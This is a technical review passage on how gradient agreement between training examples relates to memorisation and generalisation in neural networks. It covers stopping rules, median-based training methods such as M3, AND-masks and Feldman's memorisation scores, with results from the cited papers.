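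Ω, a measure of gradient alignment within classes, fell along with test accuracy on all three datasets. Memorisation persisted over a wide range of first-layer learning rates and in a four-layer network.

With ReLU neurons, accuracy and alignment both dropped less. Any drop is surprising, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by ten only multiplies its output by ten. Mehta and colleagues trace the effect to the loss function. When the outputs of a ten-class network are close to zero, the network gives every class a probability of 0.1, so all images of one class have the same prediction error. When the outputs are very large, it gives a single class a probability of 1 for each image. A correctly classified image then contributes no error, and two misclassified images may have errors that point towards different classes. If the predicted classes are random, Ω for the error vectors falls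 from 1 to about 0.56.

Mehta and colleagues also compared architectures on CIFAR-10, using the two-layer network, a small convolutional network, and two much larger image classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The alignment of the last hidden layer's activations, which are computed with every prediction, rose with test accuracy. They did not compute gradients for this comparison. The result supports gradient alignment only indirectly, because gradients also depend on the prediction errors.

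Even for the initial scale, alignment tracked generalisation only down to a certain value. Below it, activations kept becoming more aligned but generalisation stopped improving, so always choosing the most aligned network would have meant picking too small a scale.

### Why gradient diversity missed the change

Gradient diversity did not track generalisation in these experiments. This is awkward for the coherent gradients hypothesis, because m-coherence, the reciprocal of gradient diversity, did distinguish photographs from noise.

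Class structure could explain the conflict. Consider the last layer of an untrained network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, and a sample of 1,000 images with 100 from each class. Suppose that the activations of any two images have the same cosine, ρ, and the same length. The gradients of two images from the same class then also have a cosine of ρ. For two images from different classes the cosine is −ρ/9, because raising the output for one class works against the other. Each image has 99 partners in its own class and 900 in other classes, so

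m-coherence = 1 + 99ρ − 900 × ρ/9 = 1 − ρ

| ρ | Within-class Ω | m-coherence | Gradient diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 |

As gradients within each class become more alike, m-coherence falls, although a measure of agreement should rise. But Ω is also flawed, since it can be high merely because the network produces similar activations for all images. If activations had a cosine of 0.9 within classes and 0.8 between them, Ω would still be 0.9, while m-coherence would rise from 0.1 to 10.1. So m-coherence responds to features that distinguish the classes.

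Self-similarity is a less likely cause. It adds 1 to every network's m-coherence, so it cannot change the networks' order when the samples are the same size, but it can hide small differences. With 256 examples and an average cosine of 0.0008, diversity is 0.83, not far from the value of 1 for unrelated gradients.

Chatterjee and Zielinski varied the data while keeping the network fixed, whereas Mehta and colleagues compared different networks on the same data. A measure can work for one of these comparisons and not the other.

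### Gradient disparity as a stopping rule

Training for too long can lower test accuracy, especially when some labels are wrong. Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, propose watching the distance between the gradients of two training batches:

gradient disparity = ‖g₁ − g₂‖

Suppose that a step uses batch 1. The loss on batch 2 will usually end up higher than if the step had used batch 2 itself. To first order, the difference is η g₂ · (g₂ − g₁). Adding the corresponding penalty for batch 1 gives

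total penalty ≈ η ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

With η = 0.01, the total penalty is 0.02 for the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0.98 for (3, 4) and (−4, −3). A large penalty means that at each step the network learns something specific to that step's batch. Forouzesh and Thiran also derive a probabilistic bound on the penalty that depends on the same distance between gradients.

Their rule averages the disparity over all pairs among five batches and stops training once the average has risen in five epochs (passes over the training data), which need not be consecutive. Because gradients shrink as the network fits the data, the rule first rescales the losses so that different stages of training can be compared.

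They compared the rule with k-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into k parts and trains k times, holding out a different part for validation each time. On a small set of knee scans, disparity scored 0.6 to 2.0 points higher out of 100 for all three diagnoses, but results varied by up to 4 points between runs. Part of the advantage may come from training on all the data at once.

They also tried other measures of gradient agreement as stopping rules, ending training at the fifth fall in each. These are the results for an AlexNet trained on MNIST with half of the labels randomised:

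| Stopping rule | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Best moment in hindsight | 13.76 |
| Gradient disparity or gradient variance | 16.66 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 17.86 |
| Sign of the dot product | 24.63 |
| No early stopping | 25.72 |
| Within-class Ω | 29.40 |
| Cosine, or GSNR | 35.68 |
| Dot product | 37.92 |

Most of the alignment measures did worse than not stopping at all. Alignment tends to rise and then fall on any kind of data, so it may fall long before the network starts to overfit. The sign of the dot product beat cross-validation in one of the four settings tested, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with half the labels randomised, but only disparity and variance beat it consistently.

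Disparity and variance stopped training at the same moments because they are closely related. For two independent batches of b examples, the expected squared distance between their gradients is 2V/b, where V is the total variance of the per-example gradients. The alignment terms cancel on average for independent batches, although Forouzesh and Thiran describe disparity as combining variance with alignment. They found that disparity usually correlated better with test loss than variance did, possibly in part because they averaged distances for disparity and squared distances for variance.

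Both the length and the direction of the gradients seem to be useful signals. Mislabelled examples keep long gradients after the network has fitted the others, which raises the variance of the gradients. Cosines ignore length, and in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with various amounts of label noise, the cosine between batch gradients had essentially no correlation with test accuracy (−0.009).

### Comparing gradients with weights

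Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, tested disparity on larger networks and found it unreliable. Waiting for five rises stopped training too early, and waiting for five consecutive rises mostly never stopped it. Their alternative, gradient-weight alignment (GWA), starts with a score for each training example:

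γ = cosine between the negative gradient and the current weights

Both vectors cover only the last layer. GWA combines the scores of all examples into one number:

GWA = mean of γ / (excess kurtosis of γ + 1.2)

Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is 0 for a normal distribution and 3 for a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values. If the mean score is 0.06, GWA is 0.05 for the normal distribution and 0.014 for the Laplace. This correction for heavy tails lowers GWA when a few unusual examples have extreme scores.

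Hölzl and colleagues start from a theoretical result about data that a network can classify perfectly: as training with cross-entropy loss continues, the weights settle into a fixed direction and the negative gradient comes to point the same way. They conjecture that on real data, better alignment between the weights and the negative gradient is associated with better generalisation.

GWA uses the cosine between each example's negative gradient and the weights, so it doesn't directly compare the gradients of two examples. For example, with weights (1, 1), the negative gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with the weights, although they are at right angles to each other. GWA is still indirectly linked to coherence, because weights that start near zero are roughly the sum of all past steps. In the linear toy problem, each example's cosine is 0.79 in the "real" version and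 0.5 in the "random" one. With 100 training examples instead of four, the values would be 0.71 and 0.1.

The score also has a simpler interpretation. If we leave out bias terms, the dot product of the negative last-layer gradient and the weights is

output for the labelled class − average output, weighted by the predicted probabilities

With two classes, γ reduces to the labelled class's output minus the other class's output, divided by √2 times the product of the lengths of the activation and weight vectors. This is a margin, a standard measure of how clearly a classifier favours the labelled class. For example, if the outputs are 2 and 0 and the product of the lengths is 10, γ is 0.14 when the label is the class with the higher output and −0.14 when it is the other class.

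Computing GWA added about 2.5 seconds per epoch when training a vision transformer on ImageNet with one graphics processor, whereas a single check on a validation set of 1% of the data took 16 seconds. Hölzl and colleagues collect the scores as each batch passes through the network, so the weights change slightly between the first score of an epoch and the last. But recomputing all the scores at the end of each epoch gave almost the same curve.

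Their stopping rule selects the point in training with the highest GWA, excluding the first 10% of training. They tested it on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-N, a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The validation sets hold out 10% or 1% of the training data, while the other two methods train on all of it.

| Network and data | 10% validation set | 1% validation set | Gradient disparity | GWA |
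|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.10 | 79.99 | 79.22 | 81.57 |
| Vision transformer, 9% wrong labels | 78.31 | 78.70 | 77.56 | 78.93 |
| Vision transformer, 17% wrong labels | 75.23 | 74.75 | 74.66 | 75.70 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 73.01 | 73.46 | 67.22 | 73.28 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 89.86 | 90.62 | 89.25 | 89.73 |
| ConvNeXt, 9% wrong labels | 85.33 | 86.05 | 84.95 | 86.08 |
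| ConvNeXt, 17% wrong labels | 82.30 | 83.01 | 81.71 | 82.55 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 71.24 | 71.60 | 71.23 | 71.25 |

GWA and the 1% validation set were each best in four of the eight rows. Most of the differences were smaller than the spread between runs, which was often around one percentage point. In the last row, the disparity rule never stopped training and did about as well as GWA, so early stopping brought little benefit there.

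GWA's advantage over the 10% validation set came from the extra training data. When Hölzl and colleagues gave both methods training sets of the same size, stopping with the validation set did better in all eight comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.35 points. GWA was therefore slightly worse at choosing when to stop, but training on the validation data as well usually more than made up for this.

During overfitting on the noisy dataset CIFAR-10-N, GWA tracked validation accuracy more closely than training accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.56. The average gradient length had a correlation of only 0.24 with validation accuracy, but 0.90 with training accuracy.

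However, a high GWA does not prove that a network generalises. On CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, GWA rose sharply when the network began to memorise, then declined while the mean score stayed high. This makes sense if γ is a margin, because fitting any label, right or wrong, raises the output for that label. Hölzl and colleagues argue that memorisation can be recognised from the shape of the curve, but their stopping rule uses only the peak.

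The kurtosis term can also make GWA negative when the mean score is positive. The constant 1.2 is meant to keep the denominator from going negative, but two equal, tight clusters of scores have an excess kurtosis close to −2, so a mean score of 0.1 would give a GWA of about −0.125. Hölzl and colleagues report that the scores sometimes do split into two groups late in training. They also had to change the rule for networks that start from pre-trained weights. GWA first dips as such a network adapts to the new data, so they look for a maximum only after the dip ends.

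### Large comparisons of generalisation measures

Many measures correlate with generalisation in a small set of experiments. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) warn against the common practice of varying only one or two training settings, because a setting can change both the measure and the generalisation gap without any direct link between them. They also warn against another common design, varying the share of random labels, because it produces networks unlike those that people use.

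Much of the evidence for ranking networks by alignment is limited by what the experiments varied. Mehta and colleagues varied the initial scale, and Forouzesh and Thiran varied settings such as width and batch size one at a time. Hölzl and colleagues found a strong correlation between peak alignment and test accuracy across runs, but label noise caused much of the variation in accuracy.

To get a fairer test, Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with three options for each of seven settings. They trained all the networks to about the same low loss, since differences in training loss would otherwise help predict the generalisation gap. They then compared about 40 measures by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a measure ranks the networks in the same order as their gaps, −1 if it reverses the order, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

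They also computed τ among networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings. This average, Ψ, is low for measures that only detect one influential setting. A measure that depended on a network's depth and was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.36 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

The list did not include α, stiffness or Ω. The closest measure was gradient noise, the variance of the gradients, measured after one epoch and again at the end of training. The table compares it with the best measure in the study, a form of sharpness, which reflects how easily small changes to the parameters worsen the fit. Positive values mean that more noise or sharpness goes with a larger generalisation gap.

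| Setting varied | Noise after one epoch, CIFAR-10 | Final noise, CIFAR-10 | Final noise, SVHN | Best sharpness measure, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | 0.38 | 0.12 | −0.19 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Depth | −0.52 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| Optimiser | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
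| Width | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Average (Ψ) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| All networks together (τ) | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.48 |

Final noise was a moderately good predictor on CIFAR-10. It ranked about tenth by Ψ, and its τ of 0.31 means it ordered about 66% of pairs correctly. Jiang and colleagues were struck that its correlation was positive for every setting. But on SVHN, the correlation was negative for dropout, and the overall τ was close to zero.

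Gradient noise measured after one epoch did much worse than noise measured at the end of training. When only depth varied, it tended to rank networks in the wrong order, which counts against the idea that early agreement matters most. Final noise is also weak evidence about agreement, because the mean gradient is almost zero near the end of training. The variance is then close to the mean squared length of the per-example gradients, so it mainly reflects how large they are rather than whether they point in the same direction.

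Averages such as Ψ can still hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested 24 measures derived from the same list and looked at the worst case. It compared pairs of training configurations that differed in one respect, such as a depth of two versus three, with each configuration trained from ten random starts. Every measure predicted the wrong direction of change every time for at least one pair.

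Most of the measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but most failed to predict the effect of depth. Only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference in the generalisation gap larger than random variation between runs, so there was often nothing to predict. Dziugaite and colleagues mainly discuss measures based on weight norms and sharpness, so their results do not establish how well alignment would predict generalisation. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes a later benchmark, the PGDL challenge, which researchers have used to test margin-based measures. GWA would be a natural candidate for it because its scores are close to margins.

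## Training with weak gradient directions suppressed

Most of the evidence so far comes from measuring gradients during ordinary training, which cannot rule out a third factor affecting both alignment and generalisation. Changing the training method is a stronger test. If weak directions (those found in the gradients of only one or a few examples) cause memorisation, removing them from every step should prevent it, even with the same network, data and learning rate.

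Chatterjee took the idea of suppressing weak gradient directions from random forests, which are collections of decision trees. These trees stop memorising random labels if every final group must contain a minimum number of examples. For neural networks, the coherent gradients hypothesis predicts that stronger suppression should reduce overfitting but make the training data harder to fit, and that mild suppression should only delay overfitting.

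### Clipping extreme gradients

Chatterjee's method, winsorised gradient descent, treats each parameter separately:

1. List the parameter's gradient for every example in the batch.
2. Raise the lowest c% of these values to the next lowest value, and reduce the highest c% to the next highest.
3. Average the results and update the parameter as usual.

Setting c = 0 gives ordinary training, and setting c = 50 replaces the average with the median. Suppose c = 2, the batch has 100 examples, and a parameter's gradient is 5 for a few examples and 0 for the rest. If one or two examples have the value 5, clipping reduces them to 0 and the parameter does not move. If three examples have it, the third-highest value is also 5, so clipping changes nothing. The method therefore acts like a threshold on how many examples must support a change to a parameter.

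In the linear toy problem, the median keeps all the private weights from changing. On the "real" data, only the common weight grows, and the model predicts the held-out label exactly. On the "random" data, no weight changes, so the training and held-out losses both stay at 0.5. The generalisation gap is zero in both cases, although the model learns only from the "real" data.

Chatterjee tested the method on MNIST, using a fully connected network with three hidden layers and batches of 100. With 25% label noise, about 77.5% of the labels are correct, since some random labels are right by chance. As predicted, when c was 2 or more, training accuracy did not exceed the share of correct labels at any noise level, and overfitting grew more slowly with larger c.

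Under heavy clipping, however, training and test accuracy both peaked and then fell. Chatterjee attributes this partly to the steps no longer following the downhill direction. If three examples have gradients of 10, −1 and −1 for some parameter, the mean is 2.67 but the median is −1, so a median step moves the parameter the wrong way for the three examples taken together.

With correct labels, MNIST has a small generalisation gap, which leaves little room for improvement. *Weak and Strong Gradient Directions* (Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee, 2020) therefore repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer ResNet and batches of 32. With real labels, clipping reduced the gap, and mild clipping had little effect on test accuracy. With completely random labels, clipping the two highest and two lowest gradient values for each parameter was enough to stop the network from learning the training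 set at all.

### The median of three micro-batches

Winsorising needs a separate gradient for every example, which is slow and does not work with batch normalisation. Zielinski and colleagues developed a faster method called M3. It splits each batch into three micro-batches, computes the average gradient of each, and updates every parameter with the median of its three values. The control, A3, is identical except that it uses the average of the three values.

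Suppose that six examples share a common gradient component of 1, and that each also has a private component of 1 in a parameter that affects no other example. With two examples per micro-batch, the three averages are as follows:

| | Common parameter | Private parameter of example 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-batch 1 (examples 1 and 2) | 1 | 1/2 |
| Micro-batch 2 (examples 3 and 4) | 1 | 0 |
| Micro-batch 3 (examples 5 and 6) | 1 | 0 |
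| Average (A3) | 1 | 1/6 |
| Median (M3) | 1 | 0 |

The same happens to the other five private parameters, so M3 keeps the common part and removes everything else.

M3 can also suppress patterns that only a few examples share. Suppose each micro-batch has 256 of ImageNet's 1.28 million images, and the images that share a pattern all push one parameter equally, while no other image affects it. On average, if ten images share the pattern, M3 keeps only about 0.5% of the push that averaging would give. If 1,280 images share it, about as many as in one class, M3 keeps roughly half. If a tenth of the images share it, M3 keeps almost all of the push.

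The example also assumes that private components do not overlap. The private gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles but share a first coordinate, so if the third micro-batch contributes (0, 0), the median is (1, 0) and part of the private signal remains. Most parameters of a real network also receive contributions from many images, so the three averages are scattered around a common value. A small extra contribution from one image then changes the median only if its micro-batch has the middle average. This happens a third of the time, so the expected effect is the same as with averaging. M3 should remove a private contribution only if the parameter receives little from other images, or if the contribution is large compared with the scatter. Whether these cases are common enough to matter is an empirical question.

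Chatterjee and Zielinski tested M3 by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 passes over the data, with micro-batches of 256. They also made versions of the dataset in which Gaussian noise replaced half or all of the training images. The gaps are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Training images | Gap with averaging (A3) | Gap with the median (M3) | What M3 learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 47.15 | 43.34 | Nearly the whole training set |
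| Half photographs, half noise | 77.13 | 25.90 | The photographs but not the noise |
| All noise | Close to 100 | About 0 | Nothing |

With averaging, the network fitted the photographs and the noise almost equally well by the end of training. The two methods differ only in how they combine three numbers for each parameter, so the result is strong evidence that M3 blocks something memorisation needs.

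### The rolling version and its control

M3 updates the network only once every three micro-batches. Zielinski and colleagues also tried a rolling version, RM3, which updates after every batch with the median of the current gradient and the previous two. This assumes that the gradients change little over two steps. RM3 took less than 1% longer than ordinary training, while M3 took about 30% longer.

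RM3 reuses old gradients, much like momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step. To check whether this similarity explained the results, the median was replaced with an average of the last three gradients (RA3). On ImageNet with half of the labels randomised, an 18-layer ResNet trained with RA3 behaved almost exactly as in ordinary training and fitted the corrupt examples. With RM3 it fitted the pristine examples well but not the corrupt ones, and M3 reduced the generalisation gap even further. The difference between RM3 and RA3 therefore comes from the median, not from reusing old gradients.

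### Did the networks generalise better?

A smaller gap can come from higher test accuracy or lower training accuracy. In the experiment with half noise, averaging reached about 100% training accuracy, which implies a test accuracy of about 23%. M3's training accuracy was below 50%, so its test accuracy was below 24.1%. M3 therefore narrowed the gap almost entirely by not fitting the noise, and gained at most about one percentage point on new photographs. Memorising about 640,000 noise images apparently did little harm to the network's performance on photographs.

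On clean photographs, M3 reduced the gap between training and test accuracy by 3.81 points, leaving over 90% of it. Test accuracy rose only if training accuracy fell by less than 3.81 points. Chatterjee and Zielinski report that training accuracy almost reached 100%, so a small improvement in test accuracy is plausible, but it can't have exceeded about four points. Either M3 leaves many weak directions in place, or most of the gap on clean data has another cause, such as patterns that many training images share but that don't carry over to new images.

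RM3's drawback was clearer on clean data, where it fitted only about 84% of the ImageNet training images, while ordinary training fitted all of them. Zielinski and colleagues graded each image by how many of eight networks had learned it by the time they reached 50% training accuracy. RM3 eventually fitted 99% of the images that all eight networks had learned by then, but only 61% of those that none had. The hardest third of the images accounted for about 81% of RM3's errors. Suppressing weak directions therefore also suppresses much of what a network learns from unusual real images.

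Slower training could also explain these results. Ordinary training fits noise images later than photographs, so a slower method might fit only the photographs within 90 passes. But M3 only slightly slowed the fitting of clean photographs, starting after the network had learned about half of them. A uniform slowdown therefore seems unlikely to explain why M3 learned nothing from pure noise. A slowdown that mainly affects difficult examples is harder to rule out, but this is close to what the hypothesis predicts. Stopping ordinary training at the same training accuracy as M3 and comparing test accuracies would be a useful further test.

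Both methods were also less stable than ordinary training. RM3 was unstable at the usual momentum of 0.9 but worked at lower values such as 0.7. M3 was unstable at some learning rates, and its micro-batches had to be small enough for the median to differ from the average but large enough for batch normalisation. Instability does not readily explain why a network would fit photographs but not noise, although it can limit how well the network fits its training data.

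### Keeping only parameters whose gradients agree in sign

Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, compare averaging to a logical "or", because a pattern in any one example can change the network. Their alternative, the AND-mask, leaves a parameter unchanged unless enough gradients agree on the direction. For d examples or groups of examples, it updates the parameter with the ordinary average only if

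|number of positive gradients − number of negative gradients| ≥ τ × d

With 80 examples and τ = 0.2, at least 48 gradients must have the same sign for a parameter to pass (if none are zero). If the signs were random, about 9% of parameters would pass. At τ = 0.4, which requires 56 matching signs, about 0.05% would pass. Even the lower threshold is demanding, since Liu and colleagues found an average sign agreement of about 56% for a simple network trained on real CIFAR images.

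On CIFAR-10 with random labels and batches of 80, a slightly raised threshold stopped a ResNet from memorising the training set. With the original labels, the network still converged and generalised about as well as before. The most informative experiment randomised 25% of the labels. Test accuracy peaked early and then fell under ordinary training, but improved slowly and steadily with the mask. The masked network also gave mislabelled images their wrong labels less often than chance, because it usually predicted the correct class. Unlike in the ImageNet result with noise images, the masked network did better on new data as well as failing to memorise.

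Parascandolo and colleagues were mainly interested in patterns that hold across different sources of data, which they call environments. They built a dataset, Spirals, in which each environment has its own easy shortcut to the right label, while a harder spiral pattern predicts the label in all of them. In their tests, only the AND-mask reached perfect accuracy on new environments, but they thought it was unlikely to be practical for every application.

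In *SAND-mask*, Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) tested the method more widely, on Spirals and on DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets for testing networks on unfamiliar sources, such as drawings instead of photographs. They chose the training settings using held-out data from either the training environments or the test environments. Using the test environments gives an optimistic estimate, because that data would not normally be available. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

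| Dataset | Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | AND-mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals | Training environments | 45.8 | 88.0 |
| Spirals | Test environments | 94.2 | 97.25 |
| DomainBed average | Training environments | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| DomainBed average | Test environments | 68.7 | 67.5 |

The mask did slightly worse than ordinary training on DomainBed, so its success on Spirals did not carry over to more realistic data. Even on Spirals, ordinary training could learn the shared pattern with the right settings. The mask's main advantage was needing no information about the test environments.

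Shahtalebi and colleagues attribute the mask's problems to "dead zones", where the gradients disagree and parameters get stuck. If the mask requires gradients from all 16 environments to have the same sign, and the signs are random, a parameter has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of being updated. In practice, momentum from earlier steps carried parameters through these zones, and accuracy on Spirals depended heavily on that momentum. The mask is also sensitive to noise, because a tiny gradient counts as much as a large one. Their proposed fix, a smoother mask that also depends on gradient size, scored only 49.2% on Spirals and 64.6% on DomainBed with settings chosen from the training environments.

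### Skipping steps when batches disagree

Gradient agreement filtering compares whole gradients instead of single parameters. *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization* (Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer, 2024) introduced it for training on several processors, each of which computes the gradient of one micro-batch. The method starts with a randomly chosen gradient and goes through the others in turn, adding each one whose cosine with the running sum is high enough. It then uses the average of the accepted gradients, or skips the step if no other gradient was accepted. The outcome can depend on the order. For example, if the first gradient is at right angles to all the others, the method may skip the step even if the others agree with each other.

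Chaubard and colleagues mostly used two micro-batches of 100 images, so the method either averaged both gradients or skipped the step. They tried minimum cosines between the two gradients of about −0.05 to 0.05. A cosine of 0.05 between batches of 100 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.0005 between single examples, so the method requires very little agreement between examples.

They trained ResNets on CIFAR-100, including versions with label noise, and reported improvements in validation accuracy of 0.2% to about 18%. Filtering with 200 images per step did better than ordinary training with batches of up to 1,100. They chose the best cosine threshold separately for each experiment, which may account for some of the smaller gains. Filtering may also act partly as early stopping, since gradients from different batches become less similar late in training and the method then skips more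 steps. The benefit shrank as the micro-batches grew, as it did with RM3.

### Suppressing strong directions instead

A direction that many training examples support may still be useless for data from another source. For example, colour might help a network recognise animals in photographs and paintings but not in pencil sketches. Michalkiewicz and colleagues' GSNR-guided dropout therefore does the opposite of M3 and switches off the parts of the network with the highest GSNR.

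They tested this on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, by training on three of the styles and testing on the fourth. All the methods in this comparison used an 18-layer ResNet.

| Method | Average test accuracy on PACS (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.5 |
| Switching off random regions | 79.2 |
| Switching off regions with the largest gradients | 83.15 |
| Switching off regions with the highest GSNR | 84.43 |
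| The same, with the amount learned during training | 85.84 |

Most of the improvement came from switching off influential regions rather than random ones. Choosing the influential regions by GSNR instead of gradient size added only 1.3 points. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles, the full method raised accuracy from 60.51% to 65.28%, but two competing methods scored higher, at 65.60% and 65.89%.

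With GSNR-guided dropout, the network's average GSNR was higher during much of training than without it, even though the method kept switching off the regions where GSNR was highest. Gradients also agreed more, both within and between classes. Suppressing the most dominant features at each step may lead the network to learn a wider range of shared features. These results do not contradict M3's, because M3 removes patterns that depend on individual examples, while GSNR-guided dropout reduces reliance on patterns that may be specific to the training sources.

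### Penalising long gradients

Per-example gradient regularisation leaves the averaging step alone and adds a penalty to the loss instead:

penalised loss = average loss + (λ/2) × mean of ‖gᵢ‖²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since the mean squared length equals ‖ḡ‖² + V, the penalty increases with both the size of the average gradient and the disagreement between examples. It does not target disagreement directly, because two identical gradients receive the same penalty as two of the same length at right angles.

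Meng, Cao and Zou (2023), in *Per-Example Gradient Regularization Improves Learning Signals from Noisy Data*, which the journal *Machine Learning* published in 2025, analyse when this penalty favours shared patterns. In their model, every input consists of two patches. One contains a signal μ, whose sign gives the label, and the other contains random noise ξ that is different for each example. A two-layer convolutional network can fit the training data using either patch. Early in training with n examples, the growth rates are proportional to these quantities:

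| | Growth without the penalty | Reduction due to the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | ‖μ‖² | λ‖μ‖⁴ |
| Noise of one example | ‖ξ‖²/n | λ‖ξ‖⁴/n |

The signal has an n-fold advantage because the examples share it, but strong enough noise can still grow faster. The penalty reduces each component's growth by a fraction proportional to the component's squared length. If the noise is 20 times as long as the signal, this fraction is 400 times as large for the noise. So the penalty works in this model both because the noise differs between examples and because it is much stronger than the signal.

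Meng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a network trained first with the penalty and then without it has a test error that approaches zero as the training set grows. A network trained without the penalty throughout also fits the training data, but its test error is at least 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the guaranteed difference is real but small.

In experiments with 20 synthetic training examples, all the methods fitted the training data, but only the per-example penalty brought test accuracy close to 100% at every noise level. Penalising the length of the average gradient did not have this effect, which suggests that applying the penalty per example matters. The per-example penalty also raised the test accuracy of a small convolutional network trained on MNIST images with added pixel noise, and it did not prevent learning when the images were clean.

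## How networks fit atypical and mislabelled examples

Methods such as M3, which suppress weak gradient directions, stop a network from fitting wrong labels, but they also make it miss many unusual images with correct labels. Few other training examples have gradients that help the network fit an example from either group, so it has to memorise both. Memorising mislabelled examples affects accuracy on new data differently from memorising unusual ones.

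### The memorisation score

Feldman's memorisation score for a training example is

score = P(correct when trained with the example) − P(correct when trained without it)

A prediction is "correct" if it matches the example's given label, even if that label is wrong. The probabilities are taken over random differences between training runs, such as the starting weights.

Estimating the score directly takes a lot of computation because each example needs its own networks trained without it. Reducing the estimate's standard deviation to 0.1 takes about 100 training runs per example, or 5 million for a dataset of 50,000 examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Each example is then missing from about 30% of the networks, so the same set of networks can be used to estimate every example's score. Feldman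 and Zhang trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet.

Suppose that 2,800 of 4,000 networks trained on a given image and 1,200 did not. Three images might have these results:

| Image | Correct when included | Correct when left out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 99% | 98% | 0.01 |
| Hairless cat seen from behind | 99% | 40% | 0.59 |
| Cat labelled "truck" | 98% | 1% | 0.97 |

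With this many networks, the standard error of a score is at most 0.017. The scores are probably a little higher than they would be for the full dataset, because a 70% sample contains fewer similar images to support each one. A low score does not guarantee that the network classifies the image correctly, since the score is also about 0 when the network misclassifies the image whether or not it trained on it.

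Networks usually fit almost all their training examples, so the probability of predicting an example's label correctly after training on it is close to 1. Most of the variation in memorisation scores therefore comes from the probability of predicting the label correctly when the example is left out of training. *Exploring the Memorization-Generalization Continuum in Deep Learning* (2020) uses this second probability alone as a "consistency score", which Feldman and Zhang note is typically one minus the memorisation score.

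About 32% of ImageNet images had a score of at least 0.3, and about 36% of CIFAR-100 images scored above 0.25. Images with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The features had already placed the memorised images close to others with the same label, so most of the memorisation must happen before the last layer. This is another reason not to rely on last-layer gradients alone.

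### Why memorising rare examples can help

Feldman explains memorisation by the "long tail" of rare kinds of example in natural data. Suppose that 10% of all images belong to 5,000 rare kinds, each making up 1 in 50,000 of the data. In a training set of 50,000 images, about 1,840 of these kinds occur exactly once, and new images of those kinds make up about 3.7% of the test data. If the network can recognise them only by fitting their single training example, leaving isolated examples unfitted would lower its test accuracy by up to 3.7 percentage points. The network cannot distinguish a rare but valid image from a mislabelled one using a single example, so it has to fit both to gain this accuracy.

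The gradient of a test image of one of these kinds might have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the gradient of the one similar training image, and 0 with those of the other 49,999. Its average cosine similarity would then be only 0.000016, even though whether the network classifies it correctly depends on that one training image. An example with low average alignment can therefore still be useful.

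Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by removing the 32% of ImageNet images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 when they removed the same number of images at random. The difference is modest, but the high-scoring images included mislabelled ones, and removing those probably improved accuracy.

They also looked for pairs of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class, where including the training image raised the probability of classifying the test image correctly by at least 0.15. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of these test images, only one training image had an effect that large. Removing all the training images in the pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. That drop accounts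 for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so almost all of the benefit of these training images was on the few test images that resembled them.

Some of this benefit comes from how the datasets were collected. When a training image raised the probability by more than 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs looked similar without coming from the same series.

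Since memorisation matters most for rare kinds of example, limiting it does the most harm to under-represented groups. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers too often treat atypical examples and noise as the same thing. They warn that privacy methods designed to suppress the memorisation of noise also discard atypical examples that a model needs in order to be fair.

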